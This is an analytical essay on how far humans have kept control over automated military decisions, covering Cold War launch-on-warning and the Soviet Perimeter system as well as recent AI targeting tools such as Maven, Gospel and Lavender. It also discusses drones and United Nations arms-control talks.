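Clifford Johnson, a computer manager at Stanford University, sued Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger, arguing that launch on warning would in effect hand the decision to fire to a machine. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility backed the suit. Johnson's complaint covered any procedures under which the United States might fire nuclear missiles in response to an electronic warning, before anyone had conclusively confirmed that hostilities had begun.

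Johnson's lawyer, Claudia Brisson, made two constitutional arguments at the July 1985 hearing, according to the transcript (U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, 1985). She said that such a launch would begin a war before Congress could declare one, and that the President would be giving his own power to wage war to a computer, which Congress could not make constitutional by approving it. One judge summarised the theory as being that "the decision whether to strike would be turned over to a computer".

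The government's lawyer, John Penrose, said the question was whether courts should consider launch on warning at all, since the Constitution left military and diplomatic affairs to Congress and the President. He did not defend the policy on its merits. When he suggested that a nuclear launch might count as limited military action because it would be limited in time, a judge replied that it would be "very limited in time for everyone".

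Brisson had more trouble with the facts. The judges asked whether the capability existed or was only under development. She answered that it existed, then that it was "openly threatened and certainly possible", and finally that the complaint might need amending to allege it clearly. She wanted the judges to declare the practice unconstitutional, hoping that officers would later feel free to testify about their orders.

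The district court had dismissed the suit in 1984 because it raised political questions that courts were not competent to decide. In November 1985 the appeals court upheld the dismissal on a different ground. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The State* (1985), the appeals court found no evidence that the government had officially adopted such a policy, and federal courts cannot issue advisory opinions. The courts therefore never decided whether computers controlled the launch decision. The judges' remarks about computers are not findings, because a court considering such a dismissal must assume that the facts in the complaint are true.

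The best public evidence was against Johnson's broadest claim. He had attached the Hart and Goldwater report to his complaint for its count of false alarms, but the senators had also written that only trained personnel could direct any action in response to a warning. He had a stronger case for his narrower point that a President with a few minutes, a display and a list of options may approve a launch without being able to test any of the computers' information. The 1987 law requiring a human decision for boost-phase defences covered only interceptors, which Johnson's suit excluded, so neither settled who or what could order retaliation.

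### How Perimeter worked

Soviet leaders had their own reason to fear a short warning, because missiles from nearby submarines could kill them before they gave an order. In the 1970s, Soviet engineers began designing Perimeter, also known as the Dead Hand, a system to launch a retaliatory strike after the leaders were dead.

Blair described how it worked in 1993, based on interviews with Russians who had designed and run it and with American officials who corroborated key details. In a crisis, the General Staff first had to activate a radio station in a bunker outside Moscow by sending it part of the codes that unlocked the missiles. If the equipment there then detected both a break in communications with the General Staff and nuclear explosions nearby, it formed a launch order and sent it through a buried antenna to sites up to 600 miles away.

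Those sites held command rockets that carried radio transmitters. The rockets recorded the order and launched automatically. During a flight of about 30 minutes, they crossed the Soviet missile fields and broadcast the order to the nuclear missiles below, which could launch without action by their local crews.

American intelligence watched part of a test on 13 November 1984. A command rocket flew from Kapustin Yar and relayed an order to a large missile in Kazakhstan, which flew to a target area in Kamchatka 40 minutes after the first launch. The test is good evidence that the radio link worked, but outside observers could not tell from it what people had done inside the bunker.

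The rockets alone do not prove that the system was automatic. The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn't Have An Automatic "Dead Hand" Trigger* points out that the United States had a very similar rocket system for sending launch orders. The dispute is about the duty crew in the bunker.

### Was it fully automatic?

Blair wrote that a small team had to carry out "certain mechanical procedures" and that the rest was "totally automated". On this account, the team had little to judge. Blair did not explain whether the process would stop if they refused. If it would, their approval was in effect required, even if their training strongly discouraged refusal.

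Valery Yarynich, a colonel in the Soviet rocket forces who had worked on Perimeter, answered Blair in the New York Times with the article "The Doomsday Machine's Safety Catch". West Hawaii Today (2012) called the system he perfected "partially automatic". In *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (Thompson, 2009), Yarynich praised Perimeter because "we remove unique responsibility from high politicians and the military". In Thompson's account, the authority to launch passes to whoever is on duty in the bunker.

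David Hoffman, the journalist who wrote *The Dead Hand* (2009), is usually cited for a similar version. According to remarks that appear to be his, reposted by Daily Kos (2009), the crew could launch if the leaders had activated the system, communications had failed, and seismic and other sensors had detected nuclear strikes. The Soviets had drawn up plans to remove the crew altogether, but thought it too risky to leave the decision to computers and kept a "human firewall".

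An internal document from 1985 suggests that the Soviet Perimeter system was not fully automatic. In *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006), the researcher Pavel Podvig quotes Oleg Belyakov, who headed the Communist Party's department for military industry. Belyakov complained that officials had not paid enough attention to a proposal for "a fully automated retaliatory strike system" that leaders would switch on in a crisis. He probably would not have written this if Perimeter were already such a system. Podvig concludes that nobody built the automatic version and that Perimeter only transmitted orders.

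The existence of Perimeter and its command rockets is well established, since Blair's interviews, the test and Yarynich all support it. The evidence that a crew had to act is moderately strong. The best of it is Belyakov's document, because he wrote it at the time, for colleagues, and was not trying to win a public argument. However, secrecy might have kept him from knowing every detail, and somebody could have built the automatic version later. The statements by Yarynich, Thompson and Hoffman are less independent than they look. IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* notes that Thompson's article rested on an interview with Yarynich, and Hoffman also drew on him.

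The evidence that a fully automatic system was in service is weak. According to a New York Times story in the Roanoke Times (1993), some American intelligence officials doubted Blair's article altogether when it appeared, but Stephen Meyer, an expert on the Soviet military, found it "quite credible". Later evidence has confirmed most of what Blair described, but not his suggestion that the crew hardly mattered.

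According to the better-supported account, the leaders delegated their authority conditionally and in advance, the equipment determined whether the sensor conditions were met, and the crew approved the launch. It is not known what orders the crew had, or whether they could have refused. Cut off in a bunker, they would have had almost no way to check whether Moscow had been destroyed, as their instruments indicated.

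Perimeter might have made an accidental war less likely. A Soviet leader who received a doubtful warning could activate it and wait, confident that retaliation would follow if the attack was real, so he would have had less reason to launch on warning. But a single accidental or terrorist nuclear explosion in Moscow might have met two of the system's conditions at once, by setting off the sensors and cutting the lines to the General Staff. The Soviet Union also kept the system secret, which wasted most of its value as a deterrent. Yuli Kvitsinsky, a leading Soviet arms negotiator, said he "was never told about Perimeter", according to a passage of Thompson's article reproduced by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

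### Promises of human control

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin revived the idea of automatic retaliation in 2019, arguing that the United States might need an AI system, with responses decided in advance, that "detects, decides, and directs strategic forces". They worried that faster missiles would leave a President too little time. Klare reports that when asked about the idea, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, then head of the Pentagon's AI centre, answered, "No. We do not." Lowther and McGiffin renewed their case in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks, citing China's growing arsenal and Russia's nuclear threats.

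The American government, by contrast, promised in its 2022 nuclear policy review, as usually quoted, to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a President's decision to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons. In May 2024 a State Department official urged China and Russia to make similar commitments. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should maintain control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the two countries' first joint statement of this kind. Congress reportedly wrote a similar principle into the defence authorisation act that December.

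The Lima statement was short and political. It created no inspections and did not bind Russia, and a later leader of either country could abandon it. A promise about software is also harder to verify than a limit on missiles, which satellites can count. In late 2025 the United Nations General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, reportedly with the United States and Russia voting against it. Their opposition suggests that neither government wanted outsiders to define the rules, though a vote against a resolution doesn't cancel an earlier promise. The subject was still unsettled in January 2026, when the Federation of American Scientists' *On the Precipice* (2026) gave its longest chapter to AI and the future of American nuclear command.

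The American promise of 2022 also covers actions that inform the President, while the Lima statement covers only the decision to use the weapons. Klare expects governments to start by automating the steps before that decision, with software that assesses an enemy's intentions and offers commanders a short list of responses. He warns that such software would have to learn from simulations, since there are no records of a real nuclear exchange, and that a President under pressure might trust it too much. The Lima statement would allow this software as long as a person gave the final order, and would also have allowed the equipment that sent out false warnings of attack in June 1980.

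## AI in targeting, 2012 to 2026

The command computers of the Cold War worked mainly on radar tracks, using rules that programmers wrote by hand. In the 2010s armed forces began using learned systems, whose behaviour comes from training on data, to search photographs, video and intercepted messages for things to attack. These systems do much of the work that photo interpreters and intelligence analysts once did, often long before anyone aims a weapon. A commander may still approve every attack, but he increasingly depends on a computer to identify the targets.

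### Written rules and learned systems

An officer on *Vincennes* could read the rule that labelled aircraft "assumed enemy" and change its numbers. Nobody can write a rule like that for recognising a missile launcher in a satellite photograph, because the launcher may be half hidden by a tree, turned sideways or covered in snow.

Engineers collect thousands of pictures that people have labelled. A program called a neural network converts the pixels of each picture into a score, using millions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, the program compares its score with the label, shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this until it scores most pictures correctly. Nobody chooses the individual weights, and reading them rarely explains a mistake. Engineers can measure how often the program is wrong on new pictures, but the error rate may differ in another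 country or season.

Someone still has to set the threshold, the score at which the software reports a target. Suppose satellite images show 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are launchers. With a low threshold, the software reports 90 of the launchers and 99 other vehicles, so fewer than half of its reports are correct. With a high threshold, it reports 60 launchers and 10 other vehicles, so 86 per cent of its reports are correct, but it misses 40 launchers. Choosing the threshold, like choosing the values in NTDS, involves judging which mistake is worse, and the officer who receives the report may never see that judgement.

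Software can also combine different kinds of intelligence. Suppose half of the launchers and 5 per cent of other vehicles have a certain radio signal coming from nearby. Of the 189 vehicles reported at the low threshold, about 45 launchers and 5 others would have the signal, so 90 per cent of the reported vehicles with the signal would be launchers. As with the satellites and radars that watch for nuclear missiles, this works only if the sources fail independently. An old database entry based on a similar picture may contain the same mistake.

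Igloo White's computers also collected sensor reports, but its analysts judged whether trucks had caused the signals. A machine-learning system classifies the sensor data first, and people see mainly what it selects.

### A target in the Maven Smart System

By the usual account, the Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its analysts could not watch all the video that drones were recording. The Maven Smart System, software made by Palantir, grew out of that work. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that the Deputy Secretary of Defense made the system a formal programme of record in March 2026, and describes it as built for intelligence and targeting rather than for running a whole battle.

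Suppose a satellite photographs a launcher beside a road. The image enters the system with intercepted signals and other intelligence, and software marks the launcher as a possible target. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, a May 2026 CNN report by Lyngaas, describes the next step, as demonstrated by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer. A user moves the detection into a "workflow", a series of steps through which military leaders consider it. Stanley said people previously did this by moving detections between eight or nine separate systems. A commander, who can consult military lawyers, then approves or rejects the strike.

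Palantir posted the video of the demonstration, so it is weak evidence of how the system performs in war, much like IBM's films about SAGE. Public accounts also omit the details that matter most for judging the approval: whether the commander sees the original photograph or only a symbol on a map, how long he usually has, and how often anyone rejects a proposal. The evidence is enough to classify Maven as a case of approval, but not to estimate how many mistakes that approval catches.

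### What the American directive requires

The Pentagon issued its first directive on autonomy in weapons in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The revision changed "a human operator" to "an operator" in the definition of an autonomous weapon (the Federation of American Scientists quotes the 2012 wording). This made little difference, because the directive defines an operator as a person. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that Michael Horowitz, the official who presented the revision, called it "not a major policy change".

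The U.S. Department of Defense's central requirement is that a weapon's design let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate". It also requires trained operators, realistic testing against an enemy who adapts, and displays that make clear which actions the system will perform and which the operator must perform. A weapon must stay within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or prompt the operator for further input.

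Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before they enter service. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review in cases of urgent military need. Supervised weapons that defend a crewed ship or an occupied base against sudden or massed attack are exempt, apparently including Phalanx. The directive does not apply to mines, so it would not cover a mine like CAPTOR, even though nobody could stop one after laying it.

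The directive does not require a person to approve each target, and it sets no minimum time for human judgement. Horowitz also said that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". But in May 2026 a Pentagon official told CNN that the department maintained in the directive that a human operator had "always been in the loop", a phrase the revised directive still does not use.

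The directive excludes systems that are not weapons, so it is also unclear whether it covers software such as Maven. CSIS wants the Pentagon to extend the definition to any software that can select targets and direct weapons at them without further human intervention. The July 2026 article in Just Security also favoured updating the definitions, though not an overhaul. Under the present approach, the Pentagon could review a drone carefully but give much less scrutiny to the program that determines where it goes.

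President Donald Trump ordered another revision on 5 June 2026. The White House's *NATIONAL SECURITY PRESIDENTIAL MEMORANDUM/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, and required a review every year afterwards. No new version appears to have become public by early December. The memorandum requires AI systems to be "controllable", and defines this as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. A weapon could meet that definition if a person could watch it and stop it when it went wrong, even if no one approved its targets.

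The Pentagon does not always follow its guidelines on AI. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a review by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress. The office surveyed officials from ten of more than 300 projects, including some that used AI to identify targets. Four said their requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously once it was in use. The sample was small, and some projects were at an early stage. But the unit that teaches the principles had filled only three of its ten posts, which suggests the problem was wider.

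### The Iran war and the school at Minab

The American military used AI more heavily in its war with Iran, which began in February 2026, than in any earlier conflict. Sources told CNN that AI tools sifted intelligence and flagged possible targets for commanders. One of these tools was Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee, "We follow the law and humans make decisions." Another Pentagon statement, in a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, went further and denied that the department's AI "autonomously" selected or struck targets.

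These statements are good evidence of official policy, and no public evidence contradicts them on who gave the final order, but they do not establish how much the people who gave it could check. General Erik Kurilla, who commanded American forces in the region until 2025, said that his staff had built a system that could handle more than 1,000 targets every 24 hours. One person approving all of them would have 86 seconds for each. Twenty teams working at once would have nearly half an hour for each, so the total alone does not prove that reviews were hasty. Witnesses at a hearing in September 2026 told Congress that human approval might not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

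On the first day of the war, an American Tomahawk missile hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, cites United Nations and Iranian officials for a toll of at least 168 dead, more than 100 of them under 12. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. According to satellite images examined by Amnesty International, the building was inside the base's perimeter until a wall separated the two sometime between 2013 and 2016.

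That history suggests that someone may have relied on a map or target list from before the wall was built, and so taken the school for part of the base. An analyst could have made this mistake without AI by failing to update an old entry. Software could also have copied the entry into a list of proposed targets, or a classifier could have mistaken the building for a military one. In May the Pentagon was still investigating, and it was not clear whether AI had played any part.

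The widespread use of AI in the campaign makes its involvement at Minab plausible but does not prove it. Investigators would need to find out who or what first listed the building, when anyone last checked the entry, and what the commander saw before approving the strike. Some targeting experts told Bloomberg that more automation might prevent such errors, for example by comparing each target with public maps and flagging anything odd for a person to examine. Such a check might have caught this mistake if the school appeared on the maps.

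### Plans for less approval

In April 2026, between the strike and these assurances, the Pentagon approved the revised targeting doctrine, which foresees AI initiating actions while a human monitors. It did not announce the change. According to Bloomberg, the doctrine also says that the speed of future wars "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

"Monitoring" could mean a veto, if the person saw each proposed attack in time to stop it, or enabling, if he only watched a system he had switched on earlier. The authors warn against relying too heavily on AI output and call for "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but do not supply any.

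The Pentagon's suppliers have also tried to set limits. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Pentagon decided that companies must accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough for such weapons. The Pentagon took coercive measures against the company, and the dispute went to court. Trump's June memorandum directed agencies to ensure that no company could disable or restrict an AI system that troops depended on. Commanders have an obvious reason to want this, but it removes an outside check while the department's own rules are changing.

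At the end of September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to supply drones and robots to all the services (The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*). Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that it was due to begin operating by 1 October 2027. Creating such a command requires legislation, but the memo she obtained suggests that Hegseth could delegate existing powers to it if Congress did not act. The published plan leaves open whether people will approve the targets of the command's weapons.

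### Gospel and Lavender

The most detailed allegations about hurried approval concern the Israeli army in Gaza. Israel has used a system called the Gospel to recommend buildings and other structures to attack. In an interview, the former chief of staff Aviv Kochavi said it had once produced 100 targets a day, whereas analysts had previously found about 50 a year. The army has acknowledged using the Gospel and says analysts review its recommendations.

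In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 published an investigation of the Israeli army's Lavender software, based on the accounts of six unnamed intelligence officers. They said the software scored Gaza's residents on how closely they resembled known militants, and marked as many as 37,000 as suspects early in the war. The army had checked a sample and found that about 10 per cent were mistakes. Officers said they then often spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

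If the 10 percent error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it would have been marked by mistake. A check of the person's sex would have caught only the women among them. At 20 seconds each, one officer could have gone through all the names in about 206 hours, or less than nine days without a break. These checks would still count as approval, but on this account the officers caught few of the computer's mistakes. This would be a clear case of automation bias, encouraged by the procedure.

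The army replied that Lavender was only a database for comparing intelligence sources, not a list of people it could attack. It denied using AI to identify terrorists and said analysts had to check independently that each target met the rules. This does not fully contradict the allegation, because an army can require an independent check while its officers, under pressure to find targets, spend 20 seconds on it. Several officers described similar practices, which makes the allegation credible, but they were anonymous and outsiders cannot tell how common those practices were. The army could answer much of the criticism by publishing review times and the share of names that officers rejected, but it has not done so.

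### Drones that lose contact

Radio jamming is the main reason for automation in Ukraine. A small attack drone usually depends on a continuous link to its pilot, and if the enemy breaks the link, the drone crashes or drifts away. CSIS estimates that drones carry out roughly 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides, so both have worked hard on this problem.

One solution to jamming lets the drone fly the last part of the attack alone. As makers and soldiers usually describe it, the pilot locks on to a vehicle on his screen, and software then follows the vehicle's image from frame to frame and steers towards it even if the link fails. If jamming begins 500 metres from the target and the drone flies at 25 metres a second, it flies without the pilot for 20 seconds. A person chose the target, so this is approval, and under the American directive the drone would normally count as semi-autonomous.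 But once the link fails, the pilot can't call off the attack if a civilian car pulls up beside the vehicle. The software may also lose the vehicle behind smoke and switch to one the pilot never selected.

CSIS reports that a commander still decides on the attack in a typical mission in Ukraine, but that automatic target recognition and navigation assistance are already routine. Drones have therefore very likely completed attacks after losing contact with their operators. Direct evidence for particular strikes is scarcer, because it comes mostly from the drones' makers and the units that use them. A video that cuts out just before impact proves that the link failed, but it doesn't show what the drone hit.

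A drone that searches an area and attacks whatever it recognises would be a much larger step, since the crew would enable it without having seen any target. Russia's V2U is the usual example. CSIS calls the V2U fully autonomous and writes that Russia is already fielding such systems, but says in the same analysis that nobody has fielded true autonomy from start to finish. Ukrainian specialists have reportedly found a powerful computer in the wreckage of these drones. This is evidence that a V2U might be able to choose a target, but it does not show whether one has.

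| Case | Human control | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Maven in the Iran war | Approval | Fielded practice |
| AI contributing to the Minab strike | A commander approved the strike, AI's part unknown | Unproven |
| AI initiating attacks while a human monitors | Veto or enabling | Plan |
| Gospel | Approval | Fielded practice |
| Lavender with a 20-second check | Approval | Allegation, which the army disputes |
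| Drone finishing an attack on a target its pilot chose | Approval, with no way to stop it once the link fails | Fielded practice |
| Drone finding its own target, such as the V2U | Enabling | Reported, but the evidence conflicts |

### The United Nations talks

Governments have discussed limits on autonomous weapons at the United Nations for 13 years. In November 2026 the parties to a treaty on conventional weapons met in Geneva for a conference they hold every five years. Beforehand, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called for a one-year mandate to negotiate binding rules.

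The campaigners did not get what they wanted. The talks continued overnight into 21 November, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. More than 100 countries favoured a new treaty, but the conference made decisions by consensus. Russia obstructed stricter limits, and the United States did not support binding rules either. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that the 128 countries agreed only to keep talking until 2028. They did not commit to making any eventual rules binding.

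Even a successful negotiation might not have covered some of the systems that have caused the most concern. Human Rights Watch describes autonomous weapons as selecting and engaging targets "based on sensor processing rather than human input". That description would cover a drone that finds its own target, and probably Phalanx. It would be much harder to apply to Maven or Lavender, because a person approves each attack, even if the approval takes only 20 seconds.

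## Arguments from the Cold War record to future systems

People who argue about military AI often cite the older systems but draw opposite lessons from them. Some expect computers to go on advising because that is mostly what they have done. Others point out that warships have had automatic firing modes for more than forty years and conclude that AI weapons are nothing new. Still others predict that fast weapons will force people to give up the decision, or that people will keep it in name only. All four arguments need a further assumption to apply the record to future systems, and that assumption is usually less well supported than the history.

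### "Computers have only advised"

The simplest argument is that military computers have advised while people decided, and that this will continue. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, quote Lord Astor, a British defence minister, who told Parliament in 2014 that in British operations "every release of weapons is authorised by a human". He acknowledged that a few defensive weapons, such as Phalanx, find their own targets, but said a person still had to authorise their fire. Crews switch Phalanx to automatic mode before any missile has appeared, so his statement is true only if "authorised" covers turning on that mode as well as approving a particular shot.

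The claim that military computers have only advised is false in general. Safeguard's computers would have selected targets and launched missiles once people had authorized their release, and Patriot crews used an automatic mode in two wars. The narrower claim that people have kept the decision to retaliate with nuclear weapons has much better support. *The Impact of AI on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (2019), published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), compares nuclear command to a dumb-bell. One weight is detection and warning, the other is everything that follows a decision to launch, and both are often highly automated. The bar between them is assessment and decision, which people have kept "so far as is known".

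Even the narrower claim is a poor guide to future systems without some idea of why people kept the decision. Better computers would remove one possible reason, that computers were unreliable, but not another, that somebody had to hold command authority and answer for the result. The Navy made NTDS advisory for both reasons, and it is impossible to say which would have mattered more if the software had worked from the start.

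*Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022) gives a better version of the argument, which doesn't depend on precedent. It says that AI cannot replace human judgement in command. The OODA loop is the military theorist John Boyd's model of decisions as a cycle of observation, orientation, decision and action. Orientation means making sense of events in the light of experience, culture and purpose, which machines can't do, according to the article. Machine learning finds patterns in past data, which works when events repeat. But in war an opponent reacts, and there is hardly any data on some events, such as nuclear war. The article therefore predicts that people will matter more as AI spreads.

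That may be right about what AI can do well, but armed forces sometimes use machines for jobs the machines do badly. Early studies found Patriot's rules brittle, but crews still switched to automatic mode when Iraq fired Scuds. According to the article, the line between a machine's prediction and a person's judgement will also blur. If software predicts that a convoy will attack within the hour, an officer may feel that nothing is left to decide, even though the software has only advised him.

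Governments' promises are better evidence than precedent that humans will keep control. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, notes that the United States, Britain, France and China have all said they will not integrate AI into key decisions about nuclear weapons. But most warfare isn't nuclear, and the Pentagon, in its 2026 targeting doctrine, already foresees less human approval elsewhere. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, argues that the Department of Defense should have "meaningful human control" of AI, a phrase campaigners use for control that amounts to more than pressing a button when a computer recommends it. His need to argue for this suggests that human control is not sure to continue.

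### "Machines have fired for decades"

The second argument is that machines in automatic modes have selected targets and fired at them since the 1970s, most governments have accepted this, and AI weapons would do the same thing with better software. Vice Admiral Jon Hill, director of the U.S. Missile Defense Agency, said something similar in 2019. Bode and Watts quote him as saying that many American weapons had contained AI 15 or 20 years earlier, in the form it took at the time.

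The history is sound, but governments and campaigners accepted those weapons partly because of their limits. In 2020 even the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a treaty against autonomous weapons, thought Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome seemed to remain under meaningful human control. It reasoned that they operate within tight limits and in fairly controlled surroundings, target munitions rather than people, and let a person override them. Someone can consistently accept Phalanx for these reasons and reject a drone that searches for people to attack.

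| | Older automatic modes | A possible AI weapon | Size of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | Missiles, aircraft, submarines | Vehicles, buildings or people | Large |
| Area | Around a ship, base or battery | Wherever the weapon can search | Large |
| Classification | Rules written by hand | Learned from data | Moderate |
| Crew | Usually at the console | Perhaps far away or out of contact | Moderate, since CAPTOR had no crew either |

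The area matters because it determines how many harmless things the weapon encounters. Suppose an old weapon and a new one each mistake one harmless object in 1,000 for a target. If ten harmless objects pass through the sector of a ship's gun while it is in automatic mode, the expected number of mistakes is 0.01. For a drone that examines 5,000 civilian vehicles in a city, the expected number is five, or 500 times as many.

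Human targets add a problem that Phalanx never had, because whether a soldier may attack someone depends on what that person is doing as well as what he looks like. An enemy soldier may be surrendering or badly wounded, and a farmer may carry a rifle to protect his animals. Some critics claim that machines can never comply with the law of war because they lack human understanding and compassion. *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (Heller, 2023) argues that such criticisms put too much weight on being human. The *Vincennes* case gives this argument some support, since the ship's crew misread correct data under stress and killed 290 people. But even if people are bad at recognising lawful targets, machines may not be good at it, and decades of shooting at missiles provide no evidence either way.

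Written rules, like learned ones, can have effects that nobody predicted. According to Bode and Watts, Patriot runs on more than 3.5 million lines of code, so no officer could have predicted everything it would do by reading the program. Its written criteria for anti-radiation missiles also fit a Tornado aircraft coming in to land. Still, British investigators could identify those criteria afterwards and explain why the aircraft met them. Engineers can retrain a learned system that makes a similar mistake, but they may never find the rule that caused it.

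The argument from precedent is therefore fairly good for a ship's gun that uses a learned classifier but still fires only at fast objects close to the ship, and poor for a drone searching a town, because the Cold War record contains almost nothing comparable to the drone.

### "Speed forces delegation"

The third argument is a prediction, and it runs as follows:

1. Weapons, and the software that directs them, keep getting faster.
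2. Above a certain speed, people cannot decide in time.
3. A side that waits for people to decide will lose to one that doesn't.
4. Armed forces will therefore let computers decide, whether they want to or not.

Hill said that, given the speeds involved in missile defence, "there's no other answer" than to use AI. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, apply the argument to war in general. They think competition could push armed forces to hand control to AI even if this is in nobody's interest, and that accidents could then escalate before people could intervene.

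Missile and ship defence fit the prediction well. On the round numbers used earlier, an officer would have had eight seconds to approve a Sprint launch, so Safeguard's designers did not require his approval. Nuclear retaliation fits badly, because the decision stayed with people even though a President might have had nine minutes to make it, or almost none. SIPRI finds that until the 1980s both superpowers seemed reluctant to let machines make the higher judgements, outside special cases such as missile defence. The United States had rockets that could broadcast launch orders, like Perimeter's, but never built them into a similar system because it feared an accident. The better evidence is that Perimeter itself kept a human crew.

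The third premise explains the difference. Waiting for a person is disastrous in some situations and merely costly in others. Let *p* be the chance that an alarm is genuine, *L* the extra loss from holding fire if it is, and *C* the loss from firing if it is false. Firing at once is better when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means when

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

The values below are invented, but they illustrate how much the threshold can vary.

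| Situation | Loss from firing at a false alarm (*C*) | Extra loss from waiting if the attack is real (*L*) | Fire at once if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast object about to hit a ship | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| Nuclear attack, most forces in vulnerable silos | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| Nuclear attack, submarines certain to survive | 1,000 | 10 | 99% |

A country in the last situation has good reason to let people check the warning, however fast the missiles are. Horowitz reaches the same conclusion without the arithmetic, arguing that the more confident a state is that it could retaliate after an attack, the less likely it is to take dangerous risks with AI in its nuclear forces. This is the best reply to the speed argument because a government can act on it, by spending money on submarines and on communications that would survive an attack instead of on faster decisions.

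The reply doesn't help a ship's crew, who can't wait for a missile to hit them. A government also can't assume that its nuclear forces will always be safe. SIPRI (2025) warns that autonomous weapons able to attack nuclear forces could make a country less confident that it can retaliate, and that AI outside the nuclear forces could give leaders less time in a crisis. If an enemy could use AI to find submarines, for instance, a country would stand to lose more by waiting, and the third situation would become more like the second.

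The armed forces' own choices also help make the first premise true. Bode and Watts liken the demand for faster reactions to a self-fulfilling prophecy, and when one side automates, the other has a reason to follow. Enemark, in *Written Evidence (AIW0004)*, submitted to the British Parliament, describes the fear that conflicts will escalate more quickly if attack and defence become too fast for people to understand. The harm from extra wars could then outweigh any reduction in the harm done by each attack. This is a good reason for governments to agree on limits, though they may not do so.

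### "Approval becomes a formality"

The fourth argument is that people keep the final decision, but it stops mattering. As computers take over more of an engagement, operators go from controlling the weapon to watching it, and they then lack the time, practice and information to catch its mistakes. Armed forces still treat having an operator present as enough. On this argument, human approval will therefore mean little in future systems, even where the law requires it.

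Bode and Watts studied human control in 28 air defence systems, which at least sixty states have operated. They traced how upgrades had changed each system, using public information from manufacturers' advertising, defence ministries, research institutes, databases and the press. Since they could not observe crews at work, they used two indirect measures of human control where they could find figures: the time a system in automatic mode needs between detecting a target and engaging it, and the number of targets it can handle at once. Several short-range systems, including the Crotale, Goalkeeper and Pantsir-S1, reportedly need about six seconds. Russia's longer-range S-400 reportedly needs nine or ten seconds and can engage up to 36 targets at once.

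They then studied four cases in which such systems shot down the wrong aircraft.

| Case | System | Apparent mistake | Firing mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | Aegis | Crew misjudged the aircraft's identity and altitude | Approval |
| Two friendly jets, Iraq war, 2003 | Patriot | Computer misclassified the targets, and people did not stop the engagements | Automatic for one, disputed for the other |
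| Malaysia Airlines 17, 2014 | Buk | Crew probably took the airliner for a military transport | Unknown |
| Ukraine International Airlines 752, 2020 | Tor-M1 | Crew reportedly took the airliner for a cruise missile | Probably manual |

A Buk missile destroyed the Malaysian airliner over eastern Ukraine, killing 298 people. A Buk battery normally has a radar vehicle and a command vehicle as well as its launchers, but this launcher was apparently operating alone in a field. Its crew would have had no connection to the civilian air traffic system and little information beyond a radar contact at 33,000 feet. The Ukrainian airliner had just left Tehran when a Tor crew shot it down, killing all 176 people aboard. Hours earlier, Iran had fired missiles at bases housing American troops, and according to an Iranian commander, the crew had heard several warnings of approaching cruise missiles. The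 operator asked for permission to fire but could not reach his superiors, and had about ten seconds to interpret what he saw.

Bode and Watts conclude that decades of such practice have created a norm, a shared sense of what is appropriate. In their view, states that buy and upgrade these systems have quietly accepted a reduced role for the operator, which could undermine the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons before diplomats agree on any rules. They want a treaty to require that operators understand how the weapon picks targets and where it tends to fail, know enough about the situation, and can question the computer's choice. They think better training would help but would not be enough.

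Bode and Watts's indirect measures are open to question. A response time of six seconds is how fast the machine can work in automatic mode, and the figure often comes from the company selling it. It isn't the time a crew normally has, and a crew may seldom use that mode. Bode and Watts acknowledge that most rules of engagement are secret and that some automatic features may go unused.

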